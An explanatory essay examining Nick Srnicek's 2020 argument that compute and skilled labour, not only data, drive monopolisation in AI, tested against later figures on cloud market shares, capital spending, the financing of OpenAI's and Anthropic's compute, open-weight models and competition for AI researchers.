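# Nick Srnicek's "Data, Compute, Labour" and the role of computing power in AI competition

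## What Srnicek argued, and the debate about data he was answering

*Data, Compute, Labour*, published on 30 June 2020, is a short essay on why a handful of firms dominate artificial intelligence. Nick Srnicek, a political economist and Senior Lecturer in Digital Economy at King's College London, wrote it for the blog of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. Most writing on AI and market power at the time dealt with the data that firms hold. Srnicek argued that two older ingredients of production, equipment and workers, do at least as much as data to keep the leading firms ahead. The equipment is compute, the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply for training and running AI models.

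Srnicek had himself written a good deal about data. His second book, *Platform Capitalism* (Polity, 2016), describes how capitalism turned to data to keep growing. As *Digital Domination and the Promise of Radical Republicanism* summarises the book, a digital platform is an infrastructure on which other parties meet, and it becomes more valuable as more people use it. Its owner gives some services away, which brings in users and their data, and makes money on others. HKW's biography *Nick Srnicek*, from December 2019, still described his next project as a study of how machine learning and "big data" generate monopolies. "Data, Compute, Labour" came out six months later, with the claim in its subtitle that the monopolisation of AI is "not just – or even primarily – a data issue".

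### What goes into a model

An AI model of the kind Srnicek had in mind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose a design and collect examples. A computer then repeats the same steps an enormous number of times: it runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training the largest models uses thousands of chips at once, and each use of a finished model requires further compute.

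*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens data to a raw material and compute to the engine that processes it, with algorithms and human capital as the other ingredients. Researchers design the model and decide what to try next, while data annotators are paid to label examples or grade the model's answers.

Ten firms can train on copies of the same dataset at once, but an hour of a chip's time can be used for only one job. Data centres and chips are also fixed capital, long-lived buildings and equipment that a firm must pay for before it can produce anything. *The AI arms race* describes data centres as factories with an extremely high ratio of fixed capital to labour. The cost of such a factory is a barrier to entry if established firms already own theirs and a newcomer cannot raise the money for one.

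### The quarrel over data

Srnicek presented his argument as a reply to two groups of writers who disagreed about whether data produces winner-takes-all markets.

The sceptics in Srnicek's account are Hal Varian, then chief economist at Google; the economists Jason Furman and Robert Seamans; and Martin Casado and Peter Lauten of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote the 2019 article *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*. A data moat is a lasting advantage over rivals from holding data they cannot get. As Srnicek reports them, the sceptics doubted that such advantages last because more data does not automatically mean more economic value. In most uses, a model that is right 95% of the time is worth little more than one that is right 94% of the time.

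Elementary statistics gives one reason to take diminishing returns to data seriously. The sampling error of an average falls with the square root of the number of observations, so a firm with a hundred times its rival's data has an error one tenth as large. If the rival's error is already small, customers may never notice the difference. Neural networks improve with data at a different rate, but their gains also shrink as data grows. On this view, an entrant with enough data to make a good enough product can compete on price or design, even if the leader has more data. Varian's employer had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but this does not affect the arithmetic.

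On the other side, Srnicek places the University of Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, and Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China. They worried that an early lead would reinforce itself. In a 2017 New York Times article, Lee described a cycle in which data improves the product, a better product brings in more data, more data attracts talent, and talent improves the product.

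This argument can hold despite the point about 94% and 95%. When two services are both free, users have no reason to choose the slightly worse one, so a small difference in quality can move a large share of them to the better service. Their behaviour then gives that service training data its rival lacks. Diminishing returns from data are also less of a limit where rare cases matter. A search engine receives unfamiliar queries every day, and additional data still helps with those. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the feedback loop argument almost unchanged, though it lists compute alongside data as a self-reinforcing advantage.

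The two sides therefore disagree about whether returns to data level off before the leading firm is too far ahead to catch, and the answer could easily differ between products. Srnicek did not try to settle this. He objected that both sides had made data the focus of the debate, and that policymakers had followed them. He quoted the European Commission's 2020 data strategy, which considered compulsory access to data in some circumstances, and mentioned similar proposals in Germany.

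Lee's circle already includes talent, so Srnicek was not the first to consider workers. But the circle leaves out compute, and Srnicek's argument relies mainly on compute.

### Compute as a barrier and as an advantage

Srnicek begins with the growth in demand for compute. The amount used in the largest training runs, he writes, had increased 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. His reference list points to a May 2018 OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. The two figures are consistent, since a 300,000-fold increase is about 18.2 doublings, which at 3.4 months each take a little over five years. Growth at that rate is more than elevenfold a year.

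The 300,000-fold increase Srnicek cites covers 2012 to 2017, so it was more than two years out of date when he used it, and he gives no figure for the time in between. It also measures operations, not money. Chips became cheaper per operation over those five years, so the cost of a leading model rose by far less than 300,000 times.

Srnicek illustrates the cost of training with AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind that plays the board game Go. An outside estimate from 2018 put the cost of training it at $35 million. The example supports his case more strongly than he says. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself and used no records of human play, so a rival with every published Go game but without the compute would have been no closer to reproducing it. Go is a favourable case, though, because its rules are fixed and a computer can generate as many games as time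 allows. It is harder to generate the data a model needs to learn medicine or law.

His third figure is the $73.5 billion that the large cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, made in capital investments in 2019. Their annual spending has since grown far beyond that. Srnicek concedes that detailed figures for data centres were not public. The total covers all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, so it is an upper limit on what the three firms invested in computing. Most entrants could not afford even a fraction of it. He adds that entry was becoming more expensive because these companies had begun to design their own specialised chips.

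High costs alone would restrict AI to rich companies without widening their lead. For that lead to grow, compute must produce further advantages, and Srnicek describes several.

The most direct benefit of more compute is greater accuracy. Srnicek quotes a technical review that found a close link between a system's computing speed and improvements in its model's accuracy. With more compute, a firm can train a larger model, or train it for longer, so that it makes fewer errors.

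Srnicek next discusses the speed of experiments. He notes that AI is an empirical science and that nobody can work out in advance which settings will succeed. Developers try different hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment during training), test the result on data the model has not seen, fix what went wrong and start again. Suppose one trial takes a small firm ten days. A firm that can run the same trial in one day will have learned from ten attempts by the time the small firm finishes its first, and it can release a working model sooner.

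Fast training also helps after a model is released. The model gets worse as the world changes, so its owner has to retrain it. Firms that retrain more often offer a better service, which Srnicek expects to attract more users. Retraining requires new data, though, so a firm with spare chips but no new data gains little.

Finally, compute changes what researchers can attempt. Srnicek quotes an investor who compares a very large computer to "a time warp", because its owner can do now what others will be able to afford perhaps a decade later. Smaller firms may eventually get the resulting techniques, but by then the owner of the large computer has moved on to newer ones.

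The sceptics could raise the same objection to the first of these advantages. If an extra percentage point of accuracy is worth little when it comes from more data, it is worth just as little when it comes from more compute, and Srnicek does not address this. His argument is less vulnerable where it rests on speed and the scale of research, because a firm that develops a new kind of product years before its rivals can offer customers more than a small gain in accuracy.

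In Srnicek's cycle, compute leads to better models and better models lead to users, but he never says how users lead back to compute. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds this step in its own account of the same mechanism, in which revenue from customers pays for the next generation of infrastructure. That makes the theory easier to test, since the cycle should weaken wherever users don't pay enough to cover the machines, or wherever outside investors will pay for a newcomer's machines.

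### Skilled workers and the use of free software

In 2020 Srnicek saw a worldwide shortage of people who could use large computers efficiently. Their salaries had risen to levels that, he argues, only the largest companies could afford. As evidence, he cites the nearly £400 million that DeepMind spent on "staff and related costs" in 2018. Individual researchers' pay cannot be calculated from that figure without a headcount, but it indicates the size of the payroll a rival laboratory would have needed.

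Srnicek argues that academics were leaving universities for both high salaries and access to "immense amounts of compute". A researcher whose ideas need thousands of chips has to go where the chips are, whatever a university offers. This ties labour to fixed capital much more closely than Lee's circle does, in which data draws the talent. Srnicek's two factors are therefore not fully independent. If compute attracts researchers, some of the advantage he credits to labour is an effect of compute.

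Srnicek also argues that companies recruit through the free software they publish. Google, for example, publishes TensorFlow, a free framework (a set of ready-made software components) for building and training models. Students who learn on it learn Google's tools and ways of working. He calls such frameworks "feeder networks" that carry new talent from graduate schools towards the companies behind them.

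The mechanism is plausible, but Srnicek offers no hiring figures to show how much it matters. I doubt that it ties people closely to Google, because TensorFlow is free, so a start-up can also adopt it and hire the same graduates without retraining them. TensorFlow may still help Google by saving it the cost of training recruits and letting its engineers see who is good, but this is a more modest benefit than control over the supply of talent.

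"Labour" in the 2020 essay means these highly paid specialists. The essay does not mention data annotation, although it was already an established trade. Srnicek comes closest to a wider meaning when he remarks that open-source frameworks draw "free – and waged – labour" into a company's orbit, but there he is writing about software developers.

### His three conclusions

Srnicek first concludes that monopolisation, his word for the concentration of AI provision in a few firms, results as much from the barriers that fixed capital creates and the "virtuous cycles" around compute and labour as from data. Shearer and Davies (2025), in *Code Dependency*, similarly attribute the concentration of power to access to talent and a monopoly over critical infrastructure, and add the use of venture capital to steer research.

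Srnicek's second conclusion is that open source is a strategic tool of dominant firms, though many people regard it as a way around them. Critics had already pointed out that technology companies build proprietary products on free software. Srnicek adds that open source helps these companies recruit, and that outside developers contribute work to frameworks whose direction a company sets. In *Big AI*, van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari (2024) make a related argument about the cloud. A model that its makers call open still needs compute to train and run, and developers who build on a large company's infrastructure may serve its aims without knowing it. Smaller firms can still benefit from open source, since a company that downloads a framework saves the cost of writing one, even if Google gains more from the arrangement.

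Finally, Srnicek concludes that economic policy must look beyond data. If hardware also matters, he argues, making data freely available will achieve little and may even backfire. The largest companies would receive still more free material, and everyone else would use Amazon's servers to train models on it.

Srnicek's conclusion that open data is ineffective goes further than his premises. Even if data and compute are equally important, a law that opens up data would help firms that lack only data, though it would not be enough for firms that lack both. Someone building a small diagnostic model, for example, may need hospital records far more than a supercomputer. To justify his conclusion, Srnicek would have to show that firms short of data are nearly always short of compute too. That was a reasonable guess for the largest models in 2020, but he does not argue it for AI as a whole.

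### How much the essay claims

The essay can be read as arguing either of two theses. The weaker one is that compute and skilled labour matter as much as data. Most of Srnicek's sentences fit this reading. He writes that computational capacity is "equally as important in many cases" and that fixed capital drives monopolisation "as much" as data does. The stronger thesis, that data is not the main cause of monopolisation, appears in the subtitle and again near the end, where he writes that monopolisation is not "even primarily" about data. Data still matters under both theses, and Srnicek calls it "undoubtedly important" to the current way of building AI.

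The weaker thesis requires only evidence that firms with plenty of data and little compute cannot keep up. Srnicek's figures on training runs and capital spending make that likely, at least for the most demanding models. The stronger thesis requires a comparison he does not attempt, between firms with similar compute and very different data. Data would be secondary if those firms ended up roughly level, but not if the firms with better data kept winning.

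It is also hard to rank inputs that a producer needs together. A bakery cannot sensibly say whether flour or the oven contributes more to a loaf, only which is harder to get. Srnicek has a decent case that computing power is harder to get than data, since competitors can copy a dataset but not a data centre. The scarce input changes with the product, however. Public text was available to anyone with the means to collect it, while a bank's transaction records or a hospital's scans were not.

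Early readers mostly took the essay to be making its weaker claim. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarised it as saying that compute and labour play "an equally important role" beside data. *Dismantling AI capitalism* cites Srnicek for computing power as a condition of dominance, in addition to data extraction and competition for talent. The weaker claim is also the one his evidence supports, and it was a useful correction in 2020, when the proposals he was criticising concerned data alone.

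### The chapter of 2022

Srnicek returned to the subject in "Data, Compute, Labor", chapter 14 of *Digital Work in the Planetary Market*, an open-access book edited by Mark Graham and Fabian Ferrari and published by MIT Press in May 2022. The chapter is much longer than the blog post. It runs to about 22 pages, according to the table of contents at the bookseller Schweitzer Online, while the Ada Lovelace Institute rated the post as a nine-minute read.

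According to the editors' introduction to the book (Graham and Ferrari, 2025, in Russian translation), Srnicek asks in "Data, Compute, Labour" whether AI is a centralising technology that strengthens the concentration of power and capital. He criticises the idea that data is the only serious competitive advantage of a few Chinese and American platform companies, and names compute and labour as two key drivers of monopolisation. He also argues that the global value chain now forming around AI is deeply unequal.

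In 2020 Srnicek wrote about competition among firms and named only Western ones. The last of these points widens the subject to countries and workers far from the companies' headquarters, because studying a value chain means looking at everyone who contributes to a product and at who keeps the proceeds. The editors do not say that his chapter covers annotation work. They describe that work through other chapters, including one by Florian Schmidt on training data for self-driving cars and one by Paola Tubaro and Antonio Casilli on the people who listen to recordings from voice assistants.

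Another contributor, James Steinhoff, complicates Srnicek's claim that experts are scarce. Graham and Ferrari summarise his chapter as arguing that data science is undergoing proletarianisation, with the skill becoming less rare and the work losing content. If he is right, a shortage of specialists may be a weaker barrier to entry than a shortage of chips, because people can train for a well-paid job faster than a newcomer can build data centres.

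The later version still gives data a role. Muldoon and Wu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, cite the chapter for the claim that Western technology companies have the capital to attract highly skilled workers and to secure both proprietary datasets and computing infrastructure, such as graphics processing units, the chips used to train most AI models.

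## Does owning compute decide who can compete?

Compute can hold back a new AI firm because it is expensive for everyone, or because the companies that own it refuse to supply a rival or do so only on terms that keep the rival weak. An aluminium smelter uses enormous amounts of electricity, but the power company does not control the aluminium trade as long as every smelter can buy at the same price. That changes if the power company runs its own smelter and decides how much electricity the others get.

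Most of the evidence in Srnicek's 2020 essay is about the cost of computing power. Ownership is a source of power in itself only if the large cloud companies supply computing power to firms they also compete with. They appear to, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google all rent out computing power and make AI models. But a newcomer may build a competitive model and still have to operate on its supplier's terms or give its supplier most of the profit. Whether a newcomer can enter the market, how much it depends on its supplier, and who gets the profit are therefore separate questions.

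### The stack in *Silicon Empires*

Srnicek updated his argument in *Silicon Empires*, which Polity published in October 2025. The book divides the industry into four layers: hardware, infrastructure, models and applications. One company dominates hardware, three dominate infrastructure, and dozens make models. Srnicek finds the future of applications, the products built on the models, hardest to predict.

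The book puts Nvidia's share of the hardware market at 92%. More recently, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths in November 2026, while the Chinese news service Cailianshe put its share of the AI accelerator market at about 90% in August 2026. These figures probably differ because chip sales exclude most of the chips Google builds for its own data centres, while total computing power includes them. Srnicek warns that outsiders underestimate Google's chips, known as TPUs, because Google does not publish how many it uses.

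Nvidia still charges prices like a firm with few competitors. Cailianshe reports that a top accelerator sells for about $30,000 and that Nvidia's margin is 75%, about 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. The large cloud companies pay these prices. They depend on Nvidia for the most powerful chips, and Srnicek describes their own chip designs as an attempt to escape this dependence. In 2020, he presented the same designs as a further barrier to newcomers.

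The book puts the three large cloud companies' combined share of the global cloud market at 64%. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports 61% for the third quarter of 2026, with Amazon at 26%, Microsoft at 19% and Google at 16%. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), their combined share had risen from 61% to 63% over the previous two years, so it fell back to 61% within a year. SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI, now has 3%, and Anthropic and the specialist cloud provider CoreWeave have 2% each.

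The drop is small, and because the whole market grew to $168 billion for the quarter, the three companies' part of it still rose from roughly $67 billion to $102 billion in a year. These figures also cover ordinary business computing, so they are only a rough guide to who controls AI compute.

CoreWeave is one of the newer firms, often called neo-clouds, that mainly rent out AI chips. Srnicek thinks they survive because demand for compute exceeds supply and because they can keep their fixed costs below those of the large companies. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, is more skeptical. It points to the documents CoreWeave filed before going public in 2025, which showed heavy debts and an almost complete reliance on large technology companies such as Microsoft, which were both its customers and its biggest competitors.

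The model layer looks crowded by comparison, but few firms can release a model that competes with the best. In 2023, 96 organisations released 182 new general-purpose models, most of them open. S&P Global (2026) nevertheless describes Anthropic and OpenAI as largely dominating the supply of models.

### Four ways of making money from the stack

Srnicek also describes four strategies for capturing the value of AI, and names a company for each. Amazon follows an infrastructure strategy, which Public Seminar's review describes as collecting rent on cloud services from as many users as possible. Amazon can profit whichever model its customers prefer. OpenAI's frontier strategy is to build the most advanced general-purpose model and attract a mass of users to it. According to the same review, Google's conglomerate strategy is to make AI tools for particular industries. Google can do this with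 its own chips, data centres, research laboratory and products.

Meta's open strategy was to publish its models' trained parameters. Srnicek says companies release open models partly as advertising and partly to draw customers to their other services. But in *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, a 2026 podcast interview by The Blockchain Socialist, he noted that Meta had kept its newest model closed.

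Amazon's strategy is the only one that makes money directly from owning compute. The other three need compute to sell something else, and a company could in principle pursue them with rented machines.

### What the owners now spend

According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the large cloud companies told investors in October 2026 to expect capital spending for the year of $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google and $170 billion at Microsoft. Together, that is about eight times the $73.5 billion Srnicek cited for the same three companies in 2019. Meta plans another $135–145 billion. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capital spending by the largest data-centre companies at $97 billion in 2020 and $416 billion in 2025.

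A newcomer does not have to match these sums. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates the cost of a single 200-megawatt campus for training AI:

| Part of the campus | Cost |
|---|---|
| Buildings | $2.2 billion |
| Power connections | $0.4 billion |
| Chips and other computing equipment | $5.6 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion |

This is less than 2% of what the three large cloud companies expect to spend in 2026. It is still far more than an ordinary start-up can afford, so the spending figures support Srnicek's point about the cost of entry. They don't show that the cloud companies shut anyone out, since much of the money buys machines to rent to other firms.

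It isn't clear whether owning compute is profitable. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that investors are watching for tech giants' AI spending to begin producing returns. If demand is lower than expected, the owners will be left with chips that lose value quickly, while a firm on a short rental contract can stop renting when it ends.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and the price of renting

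Owning compute on a vast scale has been neither necessary nor sufficient for building one of the best models. The best evidence against Srnicek is that OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models by raising money and renting compute, without owning a cloud. Amazon, which has the largest cloud business in the world, has not produced a leading model of its own, and neither has Microsoft. Google is the only one of the three cloud companies that has.

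Srnicek argues that the two newcomers remain heavily dependent on the companies they are supposed to be disrupting. Čerkez, reviewing the book in *AI interregnum*, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI in 2023. Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic while also supplying it with compute, so part of their investment comes back to them as cloud revenue.

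The AI Now Institute gives the details for OpenAI. In the early partnership, Microsoft supplied computing power at a fraction of its normal price. In return OpenAI committed itself to spending billions on Microsoft's cloud and promised a share of its future revenue. Under the revised terms that AI Now described in 2025, OpenAI could use other suppliers, but Microsoft kept:

- 20% of OpenAI's revenue
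- access to OpenAI's intellectual property
- the exclusive right to host the service through which other developers use OpenAI's models

OpenAI was still paying Microsoft more than $1 billion a year for services.

Microsoft had real bargaining power as a supplier, and these terms are strong evidence that owners of compute can profit from AI, since a fifth of OpenAI's revenue went to a company that had rented it machines. But Microsoft was also an early investor that took a large risk, and any such investor would have wanted a share of the proceeds. It is hard to say how much of the 20% is a return on that investment and how much is the price of access to scarce compute.

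Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's sole compute supplier once OpenAI could use others, including the cloud company Oracle. OpenAI's board could also invoke a clause cutting Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology. AI Now itself says the relationship moved from exclusivity to mutual dependence. An owner of compute can dictate terms to a customer with no alternative, but that power shrinks as other suppliers appear.

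### How Anthropic borrowed its data centres

A more recent test came in November 2025, when Anthropic, with annualised revenue below $9 billion, announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses public disclosures to trace who lent the money, who owned the equipment and who would bear the losses if payments stopped. It identifies almost $50 billion of debt connected with the project.

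About $34.5 billion of this is for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, along with Blackstone and several global banks, lend the money to a company set up for the deal, which buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic defaults, the chip company Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and must then cover most of what the lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

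Epoch AI separates the debt into three parts:

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The arrangement for the buildings is similar. Project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. A company called Fluidstack rents them and supplies the space to Anthropic, while Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

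Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the leading laboratories. This is convincing for Anthropic, because lenders committed much of the money before its revenue jumped to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Anthropic's case is weaker evidence about newcomers in general, because it already had a leading model and fast-growing sales. A laboratory with neither might find no lenders at any interest rate. The debt has years to run, so nobody yet knows whether the lenders judged the risk correctly.

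The table also indicates how much the suppliers' backing was worth. Lenders provided only 13% of the chip money without Broadcom's support, and they charged 2.75 percentage points more interest on it than on the A2 debt. On $24 billion, that is $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the A2 lenders are also first in line for repayment. Van Nieuwerburgh similarly argues that AI laboratories in general have no public credit rating, so they in effect rent the creditworthiness of larger companies.

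Legal ownership matters little in this arrangement. A financing vehicle owns the racks and property developers own the buildings, and neither competes with Anthropic. The companies with bargaining power are Google and Broadcom, which supply the chips and use their credit standing to support the debt. Google is also an investor in Anthropic and one of its main competitors. At Lake Mariner in New York, one of the five sites, Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack defaults, and it received rights to buy shares in the developer in exchange for its support.

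Google has no need to use these powers as long as Anthropic pays its rent. It will have more leverage when Anthropic needs more chips and the two negotiate again. Anthropic's protection is that it also uses chips from Amazon and Nvidia. Srnicek considers this a weakness, because Anthropic cannot tailor its models to one kind of hardware as closely as Google can. He also connects Anthropic's shortage of compute in 2026 with the limits it placed on customers' use. He is probably right that using several kinds of chips is less efficient, but it also makes it harder for any one supplier to dictate terms, and Anthropic may reasonably have accepted that tradeoff.

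### Cheaper training

If engineers learn to train good models with much less compute, owning a lot of it should matter less. Many investors drew that conclusion in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day.

The AI Now Institute replies that DeepSeek's low figure covered only the final training run and that models that reason at length still perform better with more compute. It adds that people use more AI when it gets cheaper, so total demand for computing power can rise even as each task needs less.

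More efficient training lowers the cost of reaching a given standard. Suppose a leading firm has ten times the compute of its challenger, and a new method makes all training ten times as efficient. The challenger can now build what the leader could build before, but the leader can use the method too, so it keeps its tenfold advantage in training the next models. Entry therefore becomes easier for firms whose customers are content with last year's standard, but not for firms trying to compete at the frontier.

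AI Now goes further and argues that the cloud companies win either way. If compute stays scarce, they control the supply, and if it becomes cheap, their costs fall and they can sell more. The second claim is a doubtful defence of Srnicek, because cheap, plentiful compute would reduce the rent its owners can charge and leave them with expensive equipment. They might still prosper because they own popular software and reach billions of people, but their advantage would then come from access to users.

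### Open-weight models and the case of Moonshot

Open-weight models offer another way to avoid the cost of training. Their makers publish the trained parameters, so a start-up can adapt a finished model and pay only to run it. The start-up still needs compute, but it can move the model to another cloud if its supplier raises the price. Srnicek accepts that this limits what the closed laboratories can charge. Open models therefore reduce profits in the model layer and make it easier for new companies to enter the applications market, though a large cloud company may still host the models.

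How much open-weight models help depends on how far they trail the best closed models. In his 2026 interview, Srnicek estimated the gap at about six months and expected it to grow, because training costs were rising too fast for companies to give the results away. By December the best open-weight models were still some months behind. Some companies had stopped publishing their models' parameters, as Srnicek expected, but others had not. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba withheld the parameters of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November. The same month, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* lists that model first among open-weight models on an independent index.

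Moonshot's own supply of compute is less secure. Overseas data centres had allowed Chinese laboratories to use Nvidia's chips without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. That month The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

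This forecast is second-hand, but it fits Srnicek's argument that compute sets the pace of development. If Moonshot's models trail by six months on release, a model that is not replaced for a year will end up eighteen months behind. The report is weaker support for the idea that owning compute gives the cloud companies power over their rivals. Moonshot reached the top of the open-weight ranking with the help of rented chips, and the US government, rather than the cloud companies, may now take them away.

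### Whether data and users still decide

Srnicek has moved some way towards the older argument about data. In the 2026 interview he says that text from the internet no longer sets companies apart, because they all have it. He thinks a company now gets an edge from proprietary data in particular fields, which improves a model after its initial training. He mentions coding and mathematics, and expects biology, health and finance to follow. This view fits the weaker thesis of his 2020 essay much better than the stronger one.

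He also says that users are not tied to any model and switch as soon as a better one appears. That weakens both Lee's feedback loop between users and data and Srnicek's own cycle, since a company loses revenue when its customers leave.

Access to users may last longer when it comes through another product. The AI Now Institute notes that Google can offer its Gemini model to everyone who uses its search engine, and that Microsoft can add AI to office software that companies already buy. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Apple's rise is especially informative because Apple does not run a large cloud business. One day's share prices are weak evidence, but investors apparently expected cheap AI to benefit companies that already had customers.

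Google's success doesn't show which advantage matters most, because Google has compute, data and users. Meta has all three too, with billions of users and one of the world's largest data-centre budgets, yet the leading models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A shortage of compute, data or users therefore doesn't explain why Meta is behind, and an obvious next place to look is the people who build the models.

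## Skilled engineers and data annotators

Few researchers and engineers can run a large training job, and rival laboratories bid for them, so they can demand high pay and choose where to work. Data annotators are far more numerous and spread over many countries, and an employer can usually replace one quickly. A specialist who leaves a leading firm can weaken it and strengthen its rival, but a single annotator cannot. Annotation affects competition only if some firms can buy it and others cannot.

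### Whether compute attracts specialists

In Srnicek's account, compute attracts researchers, who then help its owner extend its lead. Pay has risen sharply since he wrote. In July 2025, reports spread that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million for its new "superintelligence" laboratory. Ning (2026), writing for the Chinese business site Huxiu, collects the conflicting statements about these offers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann both confirmed that Meta was making them, and Mann called them cheap compared with the value these companies create. Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay.

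Ning attributes these sums to the cost of wasted compute. A badly configured training run on tens of thousands of chips can waste tens of millions of yuan within days, so a person who prevents one such failure is worth a very high salary. The same skill is worth more to a firm with more chips. An engineer who makes training 5% more efficient saves $5 million on a compute budget of $100 million, but $500 million on a budget of $10 billion. This argument is stronger than Srnicek's, which was only that large companies can afford high salaries, because it explains why they have a reason to outbid everyone else.

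But outbidding rivals has not been enough to build up a research staff. According to figures Ning cites from the data provider People in AI, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. On the same measure, Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150%, though the company rented its compute and was short of it in 2026. The median Anthropic researcher had been there for only 0.8 years, which follows from the growth and doesn't necessarily mean turnover was high. When a staff grows by 150% in a year, at least 60% of its members joined during that year.

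Writing on the Chinese technology site IT168, Zhong (2026) reports that SignalFire, a firm that tracks AI hiring, found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Zhong also cites The Atlantic's count of more than 80 professors who had left American universities for Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic over several years.

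Compute probably helps draw researchers out of universities, as Srnicek argued, but it explains much less about which of these four companies they choose. Researchers may choose Anthropic for its success, its stated mission or the rising value of its shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned staff that more and more recruits come for the money, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026).

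### What specialists take with them

Talent can compound a firm's lead only if the firm keeps what its people know. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn describes this knowledge as a "recipe" that covers how large to make a model, how to mix the training data, what order of training works, and which experiments failed. People learn it by running very large training jobs, and only a few companies have the chips for that. One recruiter told the site that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

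This supports Srnicek's argument, since the shortage of experts is partly a result of the shortage of compute. It also limits the argument, because researchers take their methods with them when they change employers. Wallstreetcn reports that a researcher who had been a core contributor to the models of the Chinese laboratory Zhipu moved to Moonshot and worked on its K3 model, contributing mainly to coding, which was Zhipu's speciality. Some candidates reveal their team's methods even earlier, in job interviews.

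Such moves often benefit another large company. According to *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), more than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's leading internet firms within a year, while pay for elite specialists reached 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team, and roughly 30 of them went to Tencent. This increased competition among the largest firms without adding a new one. Others who left founded companies that apply AI in particular industries, where they do not have to pay for pre-training. Recruiters think only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to spend heavily on it.

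Specialists do sometimes start direct rivals, and Anthropic is the best example. Amodei, whose 2018 compute figures Srnicek used, was at OpenAI at the time and later left with several colleagues to start Anthropic. OpenAI's early lead in talent therefore produced its strongest competitor. Anthropic needed investors and cloud companies to supply the compute, but they did so because of who the founders were.

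Thinking Machines Lab, another start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, has found it harder to keep its people. Ifeng reports that it lost four co-founders within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, announced her departure on 27 July 2026, citing exhaustion, and two days later reports said she was at OpenAI. In August, Meta hired another co-founder, Luke Metz, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). Engineers' freedom to leave their employers makes such start-ups possible, but it also allows richer companies to hire away the start-ups' own staff.

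### Control without ownership

A large company can also hire a start-up's leading staff all at once, which Srnicek calls "control without ownership". *AI interregnum* explains that this gives the company the start-up's knowledge without the regulatory scrutiny that takeovers receive.

*The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes deals in which a large company hires a start-up's founders and best engineers and pays the start-up for a licence to its technology. The company usually buys no shares or only a minority, so the start-up remains a separate legal entity and the deal avoids the notification and waiting period that American law requires for large acquisitions. Part of the licence fee goes to the start-up's investors, who might otherwise sue the founders for leaving.

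| Start-up | Hiring company | Date | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft | March 2024 | About $650 million, of which $620 million for the licence |
| Adept | Amazon | June 2024 | Investors recovered the $414 million they had put in |
| Character.AI | Google | August 2024 | $2.7 billion |
| Enfabrica | Nvidia | September 2025 | More than $900 million in cash and shares |

Hutchinson argues that the buyers mainly wanted the people, although most of the price is formally for licences. Google employees told The Wall Street Journal they did not know what the company would do with the technology it had licensed from Character.AI.

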